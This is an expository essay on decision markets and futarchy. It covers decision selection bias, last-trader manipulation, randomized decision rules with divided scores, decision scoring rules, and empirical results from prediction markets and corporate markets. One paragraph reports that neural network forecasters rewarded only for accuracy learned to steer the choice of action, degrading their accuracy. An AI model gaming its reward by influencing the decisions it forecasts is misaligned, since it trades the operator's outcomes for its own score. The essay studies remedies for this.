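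The proof assumes that the trader expects to learn something about the coin from the closing price. Otherwise, the chance of heads would be the same above and below the threshold, so two beliefs that agreed about one would have to agree about the other. The proof also treats the closing price as independent of her bid. Both assumptions are reasonable for a small trader early in a market, but neither holds for someone who sets the final price and knows it. The theorem concerns honest bids, but a market can choose the best action without them if it overprices every action by a similar amount.

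### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions of the two-coin market. He replies that the bias arises only when traders set the price, then new information appears, and then the decision-maker acts on that information. A market can therefore avoid the bias by preventing this sequence. Hanson had discussed the problem in a 1999 talk, and his 2002 slides on conditional markets list it among the potential difficulties.

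He gives an example of it in *Decision Selection Bias*, where a company must decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. The share values with and without him form a point on a graph. Speculators know only that the point lies somewhere within an oval, but the decision depends on exactly where it is. Averaged over the whole oval, the share value is higher if he is dismissed. But speculators must price the shares conditional on dismissal by averaging over only the part of the oval where dismissal is better, and conditional on keeping him by averaging over only the part where keeping him is better. The price conditional on keeping him is then the higher of the two.

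A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose the shares will be worth $100 if the chief executive is dismissed. If he stays, they will be worth $120 with probability 0.4 and $80 with probability 0.6, an average of $96. The directors know which value it will be and keep him only if it is $120. The price conditional on keeping him is therefore $120, and the price conditional on dismissal is $100. An outsider who knew no more than the traders would conclude from these prices that keeping him adds $20 a share, although on that information it lowers the expected value by $4.

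Hanson chose the oval's shape to produce the worst case. He also drew ovals with other correlations between the two values and concluded that the bias seldom changes which option looks better. But how often the problem occurs in practice depends on how much decision-makers know that traders do not, which the ovals cannot show.

He proposes several remedies. One is to allow people with access to the decision-maker's information to trade, so that the price includes what they know about motives as well as facts. Suppose traders think a company's chair might dismiss the chief executive out of hatred and then damage the company to spite him. They will mark down the shares conditional on dismissal, even if they expect his successor to do better. If the rumour is false, the chair's associates can correct the price by trading.

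The decision-maker should also announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand, so that traders don't worry that she will act on later information. If she doesn't know when she will want to decide, Hanson would run a new market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In the two-coin case, if B's nature is sure to be revealed, waiting gives a 0.59 + (0.41 × 0.60) = 0.836 chance of heads. Traders would price "wait" above both coins, and the contracts on tossing A or B now would trade at their unbiased values of $0.60 and $0.59. Making some decisions at random would also remove the bias, but the random choice would sometimes be the worse option.

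These remedies assume that the decision-maker controls the action. Suppose a corporate raider may seize a company, dismiss its chief executive and wreck the share price. The price of shares conditional on the chief executive's departure will then be low, however good or bad he is at his job. Hanson proposes conditioning the market on the board's vote to dismiss him instead, because the board controls its own vote. This works unless the raider might replace the board before it votes.

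Hanson makes a more general argument in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*. If traders and the decision-maker have the same information, they will agree about what each action would do. If traders know more, the decision-maker can adopt their estimates. The bias can arise only when the decision-maker knows something that traders do not. Hanson adds that traders should use the same kind of probability as the decision-maker, and so would use causal probabilities if those are the right ones for decisions. But this does not follow, because traders may accept causal decision theory and still price contracts by what they expect them to pay at settlement. That payment determines whether they make money.

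His other argument is better. If a decision follows mechanically from inputs everyone can see, learning the decision adds no information beyond those inputs. When prices determine the decision, traders who have seen the final prices learn nothing more about the state of the world from the choice, so the conditional and causal estimates agree.

### The bid that triggers the action

In a related reply under Dynomight's post, a reader argued that the refund protects a trader only while other people decide whether the action goes ahead. If her own bid puts the action in first place, she can no longer assume that someone else found out it was good. Suppose she thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organiser will toss it if the price closes above $0.50. If she accidentally bids the price up to $0.51 five minutes before the close, she should sell at once, because she knows that her mistake,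 not someone's discovery, raised the price.

On this view, the prices of unlikely actions may be far too high without affecting the choice. In a market on cancer treatments, traders might bid up amputating the left leg, which would be the right treatment only given certain test results, because they would get their money back if the results were different. But no trader would bid it into first place before the tests unless she thought it was the best treatment.

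This reply is correct for the last bid before a decision, but it fails while useful information may still arrive. In the two-coin market with daily draws, suppose A is at $0.60 and a trader pays $0.70 for B, which makes B the leader. If the markets close before the reveal, she expects to lose $0.11 per contract. If the reveal comes first, she gains $0.30 with probability 0.59 and otherwise gets a refund. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected gain from putting the worse coin in first place is 0.5 × (−0.11) + 0.5 × 0.59 × 0.30, or about $0.03. If no reveal could follow her bid, she would expect only the $0.11 loss.

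Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she will be last has a reason to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second, leaving little time for the market to combine what different people know.

### Can the market create its own bias?

According to an argument published in January 2026, the bias appears even when prices determine the decision and nobody has inside information. Suppose someone proposes to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would slightly reduce national welfare. But traders may think the market would approve such a waste only if the economy were strong, and reject it only if the economy were weak. They would then price welfare higher if the bull is approved than if it is rejected, so the market would approve it.

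The argument has a formal model. The economy is in good or bad times, and approval is more likely in one than in the other. For a bull that costs the same in both, the price lead of approval is

(W_G − W_B) × [P(good | approval) − P(good | rejection)] − cost

where W_G and W_B are welfare in good and bad times without the bull. Suppose these are 0.80 and 0.30, the bull costs 0.05, good and bad times are equally likely, and the market approves the bull with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad ones. The lead is 0.50 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.25, although the bull's effect is −0.05. In the model's own illustration, which also sets W_G − W_B at 0.50, the market approves a harmful bull whenever the probability of good times is above 0.266.

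The algebra is correct, but the model assumes the correlation between approval and good times instead of deriving it from the prices. A futarchy would approve the bull on a lead of 0.25 in both good times and bad, so traders could infer nothing about the economy from approval. Conditional on approval, they would expect 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

The price conditional on rejection depends on what traders imagine a rejection would have meant, because rejection never happens and the exchange always refunds these contracts. If traders think it would have meant bad times, the price is 0.30, the bull gets built, and their belief is never tested by a bet that pays out. Economists call such a self-fulfilling belief a sunspot equilibrium.

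This is possible, but the belief is fragile. Suppose a trader sees no reason why rejection should mean bad times. If she buys rejection contracts until their price reaches 0.51, the market rejects the bull, her contracts stand, and they pay 0.55 on average, so her average profit is at least 0.04 per contract. The belief can last only if no such trader has enough money to change the decision, or if she takes other people's eagerness to sell as a sign that they know something bad about the economy. Small traders cannot end the belief individually, because each would get a refund.

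If the final prices did reveal the state of the economy, the correlation in the model would oddly require traders to think in good times that a rejection would prove them wrong about the economy, but in bad times that an approval would not. The argument's explanation is that a correlation saves capital. A trader who learns that times will be bad can put all her money in the market that will probably stand, instead of tying up half of it in one that the exchange will cancel. This explains why she might welcome the correlation, but not how thousands of traders would come to agree on one. An unconditional market in welfare would also let her make the same bet with no risk of cancellation.

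The second example in the argument, a bailout that looks bad because it signals a crisis, is more persuasive because it can work without any arbitrary belief. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare without a bailout is 0.80 in good times and 0.30 in bad times. A bailout would lower welfare by 0.05 in good times and raise it by 0.10 in bad times, for an average gain of 0.025. Traders expect the state of the economy to become clear before the decision, so they expect the market to approve the bailout only in bad times. Welfare is then 0.40 conditional on approval and 0.80 conditional on rejection, so the bailout appears to lower welfare by 0.40. If the decision comes after the news, the prices will have adjusted. In a crisis they will be 0.40 with the bailout and 0.30 without it, and the market will approve it. If the decision comes unexpectedly early, the market will reject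 the bailout even though it would raise welfare on average.

This is again Hanson's order of price, information and decision, but here the information reaches the decision through the market itself. It need not come from outside news. When many traders each know a little, they learn from one another's trades, so a trader who buys on Monday must allow for what Tuesday's trades will show. The January 2026 argument is therefore right that putting the market in charge is not enough, and that the danger is greatest when knowledge is widely scattered, which is also when a market would be most useful. It offers little evidence of the effect's size in practice, apart from results from some conditional markets at Ford, which have other explanations. A reply to it discussed the downside of random decisions but did not address the missing link between prices and approval.

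### Which assumptions decide the dispute

Dynomight is right about advisory markets. If officials know things that traders do not and can act on them, the difference between conditional prices can misstate the size or even the sign of the decision's effect, and more trading will not fix this. Hanson is right about markets whose prices determine the decision at a known moment, provided that no relevant information arrives between the last trades and that moment, and that traders who spot a mistaken price have enough money to correct it. Even then, prices can mislead in cases like Newcomb's problem, where something in the world depends on a prediction of the decision.

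Actual rules fall between these cases. Hanson's procedure for futarchy averages prices over each of two consecutive weeks. Information that appears in the second week can change the decision after traders have set the first week's prices, so those prices have some of the bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it starts. A shorter period would reduce the bias but give other traders less time to respond when somebody trades to sway the decision.

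## Can traders be paid so that honesty and the best choice go together?

A decision market can choose badly even if no news arrives between the last trade and the decision. The last trader may know something the prices don't reflect, and the refund rule can let her profit by bringing about the worse choice. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 for the highest-price rule.

### Profiting from the wrong choice

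A company will take action A or action B, whichever has the higher contract price. Each contract pays $1 if its action succeeds. A trades at 0.70, which is correct. B trades at 0.30, but the last trader knows that B's true chance of success is 0.60. The market pays by the logarithmic score with b = $100, so moving B from 0.30 to 0.60 would earn her an expected $19.20 if the company took B.

If she makes only this correction, the company takes A, the exchange cancels all bets on B, and she earns nothing. But she can also push A down to 0.59. The company then takes B, and the exchange cancels the bets on A, so her false report costs her nothing. She expects to earn $19.20, and the company's chance of success is ten percentage points lower than it could have been.

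If she instead bid B up to 0.71 and left A alone, she would earn only $16.44, because the company would choose B and score her on the exaggerated forecast. The last bidder therefore has a reason to be honest about the action her bid leads the company to choose, but not about the actions it leads the company to reject.

The trick is risky if somebody can trade after her. Anyone who knew A's true chance could move its price back to 0.70 and expect to earn $2.60, and she would lose the same amount. But there is always a last trader, who doesn't face this risk.

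Bad news can be profitable in the same way. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between investing in solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but an expert knows that solar's chance is really 1/3. If she reports only this, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and pays her for predicting that solar would probably lose money.

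### Dividing the score by the probability

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proposes choosing by a weighted lottery as the remedy. The decision-maker can give the best-looking action a probability close to one, but every action must have some chance of being chosen. After seeing the result, she divides each trader's score by the probability she gave the action she took.

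Let φ(a) be the probability of action a, and S(a) the score that a trader expects from her forecast for a if the company takes it. Her expected payment is

Σ φ(a) × S(a)/φ(a) = Σ S(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same payment as she would from a separate prediction market on each action, all of which settled. Influencing the choice gains her nothing, and she does best by reporting honestly on every action.

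In the example, let the company take the action with the higher price 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. These are the last trader's expected payments:

| | Highest-price rule with refunds | Lottery with divided scores |
|---|---|---|
| She corrects B and leaves A at 0.70 | $0 | $19.20 |
| She corrects B and pushes A to 0.59 | $19.20 | $16.60 |

With the lottery, she loses $2.60 on average by pushing A down, because the company still chooses A one time in a hundred and then multiplies her loss by 100.

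Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that he is more likely to mark some questions than others, they will neglect the less likely ones. He can prevent this if he gives every question some chance of being marked and divides the score by the probability of marking that question.

The decision-maker can set each action's probability after seeing the final prices, as long as traders trust her to give every action some chance. The weighting also corrects for news that arrives during trading. In the two-coin market, coin B would keep its proper price of $0.59 even if traders expected a reveal, because the organiser would occasionally toss a coin known to land tails, and those losses would be multiplied by 100.

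Chen and colleagues also proved the converse, that a payment rule can give every trader a strict reason to be honest only if every action always has a positive probability of being chosen. The proof resembles Dynomight's. If B has no chance of being chosen at some final prices, two traders who disagree only about B expect the same payment from any given report, so the rule can't give both of them a strict reason to be honest.

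A deliberate lottery is not always necessary. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers a lender who asks people for forecasts about possible borrowers and then always funds those most likely to repay. The forecasters' uncertainty about the final decision when they report can alone give them a strict incentive to be honest. This would not help with the last trader in the first example, because she knows exactly which action her report will select.

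The theorem also does not guarantee honesty from everyone, because it assumes that traders maximise the expected payment from their current report. A trader who plans to trade again might mislead others first and profit from correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

### The cost of randomising

Taking B 1% of the time lowers the company's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.699. If success is worth $10 million, the lottery costs an average of $10,000 per decision. This may be a fair price for honest forecasts, but the cost grows with the gap between the actions' expected outcomes. If the worse action would do $1 billion more damage, a 1% chance of taking it costs $10 million on average. The decision-maker can exclude options she knows are disastrous before trading starts, but if she learns from the market that an option is disastrous, she must still take it with some probability.

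The decision maker must also be willing to act on an unlucky draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, and they admit that this is not credible. If traders expect her to ignore the draw, the slower developer's real chance of being hired is zero, and they again have no reason to be honest about him.

The payments can also be large. A trader who raises the forecast of B's success from 0.30 to 0.60 will usually see the company take A. If it takes B, her score is multiplied by 100, so she gains $6,931 if B succeeds and loses $5,596 if it fails. Halving the probability of choosing B would double both amounts, and the sponsor's possible loss has no limit as that probability approaches zero. A sponsor with a fixed budget can find the smallest probability it allows for an action by dividing the largest payment the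 market might require, before scaling, by the budget. For this trade that payment is $69.31, so a budget of $2,000 requires a probability of at least 3.5%.

Wang and Pfeiffer designed a version in which traders buy contracts and cannot lose more than they pay for them. If the decision-maker takes the action and it succeeds, each contract pays $1 divided by the probability of taking that action. Otherwise it pays nothing, and there are no refunds. For example, if the company takes B with probability 0.01, each contract pays $100 if B is taken and succeeds. A trader who wants to move B's price from 0.30 to 0.60 buys 125.28 contracts for $55.96.

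| What happens | Probability | Her result with divided scores | Her result with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes A | 99% | $0 | −$55.96 |
| It takes B, which succeeds | 0.6% | +$6,931 | +$12,472 |
| It takes B, which fails | 0.4% | −$5,596 | −$55.96 |

Both versions have the same expected payment of $19.20. The contracts remove the risk of a loss she can't cover, but trading on her knowledge becomes like buying a lottery ticket that loses 99.4% of the time. Many well-informed people would decline that bet. The sponsor's largest payment is also higher than before. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that transfers the sponsor's risk to a third party.

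It is unclear whether dishonest forecasts do enough harm to justify these measures. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated simple learning programs that saw balls drawn from two urns and forecast which urn was of the desired type. When the choice was random and the scores were divided, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When the market always took the urn with the best forecast, they learned to manipulate each other, but the decisions were often still surprisingly good. Such small simulations are weak evidence about human markets, but a market with distorted prices can choose well if the best action still ranks first.

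### Shares instead of forecasts

A decision-maker who refuses to randomise can still reward honesty if she asks for less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. The decision-maker always follows the recommendation, so nobody observes what the other actions would have done. Apart from a few special cases, she can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about only two things: which action is best, and its expected utility to her.

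This is because rewarding accuracy about anything else makes predictable actions attractive. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action has one certain outcome. Under the quadratic score, another proper scoring rule, an honest forecast scores 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert would recommend the bad action.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every payment rule without this fault amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In the earlier example, each share could pay $1 if the recommended action succeeds. The first share costs almost nothing, and the price rises by one cent with each share she buys. If she recommends A, which has a 0.70 chance of success, she buys 70 shares, because the next one would cost more than she expects it to pay. The 70 shares cost about $24.50 and pay $49 on average, so she expects to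 gain about $24.50. If she recommends B, she buys 60 shares and expects to gain about $18. She therefore does best by recommending the better action, and the number of shares she buys shows its chance of success.

With several experts, the same logic rules out short-selling (bets that pay if the project fails), because someone who could profit from failure would have a reason to recommend a bad project. This differs greatly from ordinary markets, where pessimists correct prices by selling. Pay also depends less on providing useful information. In a prediction market, someone who agrees with the price expects to earn nothing, but an expert with shares expects to profit even if her information proves worthless.

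The decision-maker must also be able to state her utility function, since the shares pay out according to it. A futarchy already has an official welfare measure that can serve as this function. The decision-maker would learn only how much welfare to expect from the recommended policy, not how much better it is than the alternatives.

### Forecasting a signal

Refunds cause problems because the decision determines which forecasts can be checked. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids this by having people forecast a result that can be observed whatever the decision is. For example, a company choosing between two product lines might have private evidence about one of them, such as the result of a customer trial. Forecasters predict that result. The company then reveals it and pays them by a proper scoring rule, whichever product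 it launches.

In their simulations, the private signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. If q is the chance of success, the chance of a positive signal is 1/3 + q/3. A forecast of 0.60 for a positive signal therefore implies that q is 0.80. The company updates q using its own signal and always takes the better action.

If the company has no evidence of its own, it can give one adviser a share of its profit in return for his information and have the others forecast what he will say. It can also pay two people for agreeing with each other, penalize blind agreement, and use one of their answers as the signal. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that everyone's signals are independent given the product's true quality, and that nobody colludes. If an adviser leaked his answer to a forecaster, the forecast would be worthless.

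Forecasters also have no reason to report anything that affects the product's success but not the signal. Someone who knows that a competitor will launch a cheaper product next year can't profit from reporting it if the signal is a customer trial that has already ended. The method therefore gathers only what people know about the signal, which may be much less than what they know about the decision.

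### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) considers forecasters who compete for a fixed total, with AI systems mainly in mind. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others.

Without the subtraction, a single forecaster paid by an ordinary logarithmic score, with b at $100, expects −$69.31 if the company takes an action with a 50% chance of success. She expects −$56.23 if it takes one with a 25% chance, because the result is easier to predict. She therefore has a reason to steer the company towards the worse action. With the subtraction and two honest forecasters, the easier prediction raises both scores equally, so each forecaster gets zero whichever action the company takes.

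Under Hudson's main decision rule, the company judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it, and takes the action with the highest. If one forecaster understates how good the best action is, another can forecast it honestly, get it adopted and win on accuracy. If someone overstates how good a worse action is and the company takes it, the others can win by forecasting it honestly. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the company takes the best action and has honest forecasts for it. Among payment rules that don't depend on which outcomes the company prefers, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result.

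The proof assumes that forecasters know the true probabilities, which removes much of the reason for having a market. If they have different information, the original manipulation is possible again. Suppose Ann and Ben both give A a 0.70 chance. Ben gives B a 0.30 chance, but Ann knows that B's chance is 0.60. If Ann is honest, the company chooses A and she gets nothing, because her forecast for A is the same as Ben's. If she reports 0.71 for B, the company chooses B and she expects to beat Ben by $16.44.

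Hudson also trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks rewarded only for accuracy learned to steer the choice of action, and their accuracy across all actions improved at first, then fell sharply. With the zero-sum reward, both the forecasts and the decisions kept improving. The zero-sum reward also worked when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, so small disagreements may do little harm. But the competitors were versions of the same network and, unlike Ann and Ben, did not hold separate pieces of evidence.

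Hudson's method also lets the decision-maker limit a lottery to actions she finds acceptable, so she never has to take a terrible one to test a forecast. Forecasters with the same information still have a strict incentive to be honest about the actions in the lottery.

### Random rejection in a futarchy

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. This gives up about 5% of the benefit of good proposals. He argues that randomly adopting proposals would do more harm, because it would sometimes impose a change that traders expected to be harmful.

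The benefit depends on how often the market would have rejected the proposal anyway. A market might approve the bronze bull only because traders believe that rejection would mean bad times. Only the lottery could then cause a rejection, so rejections would be random and unrelated to the state of the economy. Contracts conditional on rejection would pay 0.55 on average, so even a small trader could profit by buying them at 0.30. The price would rise until the market rejected the bull.

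Random rejection helps much less with the bailout, which traders expect the market to approve only in a crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 50%, the market rejects the bailout half the time because there is no crisis, and the lottery rejects it during a crisis only 2.5% of the time. The price conditional on rejection therefore falls only from 0.80 to about 0.78. The price conditional on approval is 0.40, so the bailout still looks harmful.

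A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random. In the bailout case, that condition would correct the comparison. If the rejection contracts settled only when the lottery rejected an approved bailout, they would cover the same crises as the approval contracts. Their price would be 0.30, and the bailout would lead by 0.10, its true effect in a crisis. Hanson's earlier scheme had such a condition. The decision-maker would roll two dice and, if both showed one, toss a coin to decide the policy. People would look only at prices conditional on a double one, so the contracts for each option would settle on average once in 72 decisions.

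Random rejection does not stop the last trader from manipulating the market. Suppose the market is choosing between a reform and the status quo. If she is honest, the market approves the reform, a lottery rejects it 5% of the time, and she expects to make $0.96 from correcting the price of the status quo. If she instead pushes the reform's price down to 0.59, she still expects to make $19.20. Her false report costs her nothing because a reform that the market rejects is never adopted.

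### Does rare settlement make influence cheap?

A government could keep its markets advisory and settle bets only on decisions made at random. For 1% of decisions, officials would toss a coin and the contracts for the winning option would settle. For the other 99%, the exchange would cancel all bets and officials would decide after seeing the prices. Since the coin toss depends on nothing else, the prices should estimate causal effects.

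The objection is that this makes it cheap to buy influence. Suppose two firms compete for a public contract that would bring the winner $1 million in profit, and officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. If the worse firm keeps its price above its rival's, its chance of winning in the ordinary cases rises from 20% to 80%, which is worth $594,000. It can lose money on trades in its own contracts only when the coin selects it. That happens in 0.5% of decisions, so the firm would break even if it lost about $119 million each time.

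Other traders have little reason to bet against the firm. If its contracts are overpriced by $0.10, betting against one earns an expected $0.0005. Leaving $0.50 in the bank for a month at 4% a year would earn more than three times as much.

Larger payments restore the incentive to correct the price. Each firm's contracts settle in 0.5% of decisions, so the exchange would multiply gains and losses on them by 200. Suppose the market maker's b is $100,000 and the firm pushes its price from a correct 0.50 to 0.70. This costs the firm an expected $44 without the larger payments and $8,718 with them. Anyone who pushes the price back expects to earn the same amount, and the firm must then pay again to return it to 0.70.

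Even so, $8,718 is a small price for a chance at $594,000. To make a single push unprofitable, b would have to be about $6.8 million. With payments multiplied by 200, the sponsor could owe as much as $945 million on one firm's market, for a contract worth $1 million to the winner. Larger payments make influence about as expensive as in an ordinary market where every bet settles, but they don't remove the firm's outside interest in the decision. Chen, Gao and colleagues found in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* that under some conditions such interests damage a market's ability to combine information, because traders may distrust one another's bids.

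Traders can correct the price only if they have the money and time to trade before the close and will accept a small chance of a very large payment. Abolishing refunds, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts, would force the firm to pay $51,083 to push the price, whatever the officials decided. But the traders opposing it would also have to pay in advance, and nearly all of them would lose their money in any one decision, even if they were right.

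## What has happened when decision markets were tried?

Few organisations have let market prices determine their decisions, so most of the evidence comes from markets that only forecast. This evidence is still relevant because a futarchy is unlikely to choose well if its prices are poor forecasts. Researchers can now test how well prices forecast on far more data than Hanson had in 2000. In *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (2026), Lux and Sapozhnikov report that nearly $64 billion was traded on prediction markets in 2025.

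### How accurate are ordinary prediction markets?

A market is well calibrated if contracts trading at $0.70 pay out about 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the average gap between price and payout frequency was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points for sports, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment, but 11.7 points for politics. Political prices were too close to $0.50, so contracts trading at $0.75 paid out about 89% of the time. Le found the same tendency on Polymarket.

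This result is worrying because politics is the subject closest to futarchy's. But a decision market only has to rank the options correctly. If every price is too close to $0.50 in the same way, the better policy still has the higher price, though with a smaller lead. By Le's estimates, political contracts that trade at $0.70 and $0.60 a week before settlement have real chances of about 83% and 68%, so a real lead of 15 points appears as a lead of 10. The political trades on Kalshi also covered only about 850 events, so a few surprising elections could explain part of the pattern.

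Prices were also less reliable further from settlement. Averaged over all six subjects, they were almost unbiased towards $0.50 in the last hour before settlement and most biased towards it more than a month before. This matters for futarchy because its contracts would run for years. Part of the bias may arise because traders discount payoffs they have to wait for, and Hanson's index-fund shares should reduce that discount.

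*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts and found that people who paid $0.10 or less lost over 60% of their money. Large percentage losses on cheap contracts can come from small forecasting errors. If a contract costs $0.05 and pays out 3% of the time, the price is only two percentage points too high, but its buyers lose 40% on average. Cheap contracts were overpriced in heavily traded markets as well as lightly traded ones.

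Whether cheap contracts on Polymarket lose money depends on how returns are averaged. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million trades. Purchases below $0.10 lost 19.3 cents per dollar when all were pooled and 6.3 cents when every contract had equal weight, but gained 4.1 cents when every event had equal weight. An election with twenty candidates counts twenty times in the second calculation and once in the third. Cheap contracts were therefore bad bets in some large events but not in the typical one.

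Larger exchanges have not always been more accurate. *Prediction Markets?*, by Clinton and Huang, examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, which limited stakes, predicted better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges did not list all the same questions, so these percentages are not strictly comparable. But even identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, which shouldn't happen if traders quickly correct mistakes.

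Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) covers Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. Heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Its author judged that 6,797 of about 194,000 markets could be useful to anyone other than bettors, and found that these had not become more accurate since early 2025. He runs a company that provides AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the findings, and someone else might count different markets as useful.

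*How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a City AM article by one of the researchers, reports that one day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets had about 78% of the results right and analysts about 62%. The Jerusalem Post reports that, in a related paper, the researchers found that roughly 3% of Polymarket's traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. This fits Hanson's view that a market needs some well-informed traders and can tolerate many bad ones.

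A market may also fail if the few informed people have no reason to trade. According to Asterisk, Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021 attracted an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December, which they did. Many policy questions would be no more exciting to bet on, and traders would know that the exchange might cancel their bets.

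### Ford's markets on car features

Companies have tried markets on questions closer to their own decisions. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studies such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. At Ford, employees forecast weekly sales of six models for 13 weeks, and the market's mean squared error was about 25% lower than that of the company's expert forecaster. With only 78 forecasts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

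Ford's other markets were about possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Each contract paid out if a focus group showed enough interest in the feature at a stated price. Employees in marketing, engineering and design made 5,996 trades on 48 features over 15 days. They traded with an automated market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic rule and opened every contract at $0.50. The rewards were small, and in North America they consisted of a lottery for several $100 gift cards.

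These markets were not conditional in the sense used so far, though people often call them decision markets. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it never cancelled a bet. It combined the prices with the focus groups' answers to get a less noisy estimate of each feature's appeal. Decision selection bias requires cancelled bets, so it cannot explain Ford's results, which were cited as evidence of that bias in the argument about the bronze bull.

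The prices were still poor forecasts. On average, traders paid 10.6 cents more than a contract turned out to be worth, and contracts trading below $0.70 were substantially overpriced. Contracts on the most popular features were priced roughly right. The errors were in contracts on moderately popular features, which divided employees and never seem to have interested focus groups enough.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz considered several explanations:

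- **The opening price.** If few people traded, prices might simply have stayed near $0.50. But the pattern was still there after the first 100 trades in a contract, and in contracts with plenty of both buying and selling. Ford's sales markets and Koch's markets used the same software without a similar bias.
- **Optimism.** Employees may like their company's ideas too much, or may want managers to like them. At Google, people working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. There is no such information about Ford's traders.
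- **A preference for buying.** Some people would rather buy a contract than sell one. At Ford, betting on a feature always meant buying, so nobody can separate this from optimism.
- **Inexperience.** The biases in Google's markets and in Ford's sales markets had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied, as better traders bet against them and worse ones left. The features markets may not have lasted long enough for this.

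A preference for buying seems a plausible explanation, since it also appears in markets where traders have no company to be loyal to. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett 2026) found that, across 41.6 million Kalshi trades, people bet too much on "Yes" in markets that mostly settled as "No". Inexperience is harder to judge as an explanation, because Ford soon changed the rules so that contracts paid according to the market's own final price. Traders then had to guess what other traders would think instead of what customers would think.

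The prices did influence decisions. According to InternetNews' *Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market*, Ford stopped early work on the vacuum cleaner after the market showed little interest, and dropped a bicycle carrier after very low trading. These may have been good decisions, because employees overrated most features, so a low price from them was a bad sign. But Ford never sold either product, so the decisions can't be checked against sales, and a focus group's interest is only a rough guide to what sales would have been.

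Managers also reacted to forecasts in ways that accuracy scores don't capture. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and its employees bet heavily that it would fail again. A manager told a company meeting that the bets had led Google to look into the problem and change its plans, and Google made the hire the next quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had markets closed or restricted after traders predicted trouble with a project.

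### Traders who want to distort the price

Opponents of a policy might trade to influence the decision rather than to make money. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) tested a simple version of this in the laboratory by paying some traders to distort the price of an asset. Prices stayed as accurate as before, because the other traders allowed for the distortion when they decided which offers to accept. Jian and Sami (2012) found that the effect of manipulators depended on how closely related the traders' information was.

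Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) got a worse result in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, where manipulators with a single aim and plenty of money could stop a laboratory market from combining what traders knew and could mislead people who relied on its prices. Porter worked on both experiments, so the difference probably has more to do with the manipulators' resources than with the researchers' outlook. Hanson's defence of futarchy therefore depends on whether honest traders can raise as much money as the manipulators.

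Even the reassuring result may not apply to markets that make decisions. If a trader's selling leads the government to reject a good policy, the exchange cancels her trades, so she loses no money and the people who correctly bought from her make no profit. Nobody finds out what the policy would have done, so traders never learn that the price was wrong.

A trader could block a good policy by selling contracts on it, or get a bad one adopted by selling contracts on the status quo. Either way, she loses money only if she fails, because futarchy cancels bets on the rejected option. A laboratory test of futarchy would therefore have to cancel those bets too, and measure how often the market chose the better option rather than how accurate its prices were.

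### Organisations that run on token prices

The longest-running attempts to use market prices to make decisions are on blockchains. Decentralised autonomous organisations usually decide by a vote, with one vote per token, and this works badly in many of them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a survey of 21 such organisations, and in 17 of them fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled more than half the votes. Small holders have little reason to study a proposal when their votes will not affect the outcome.

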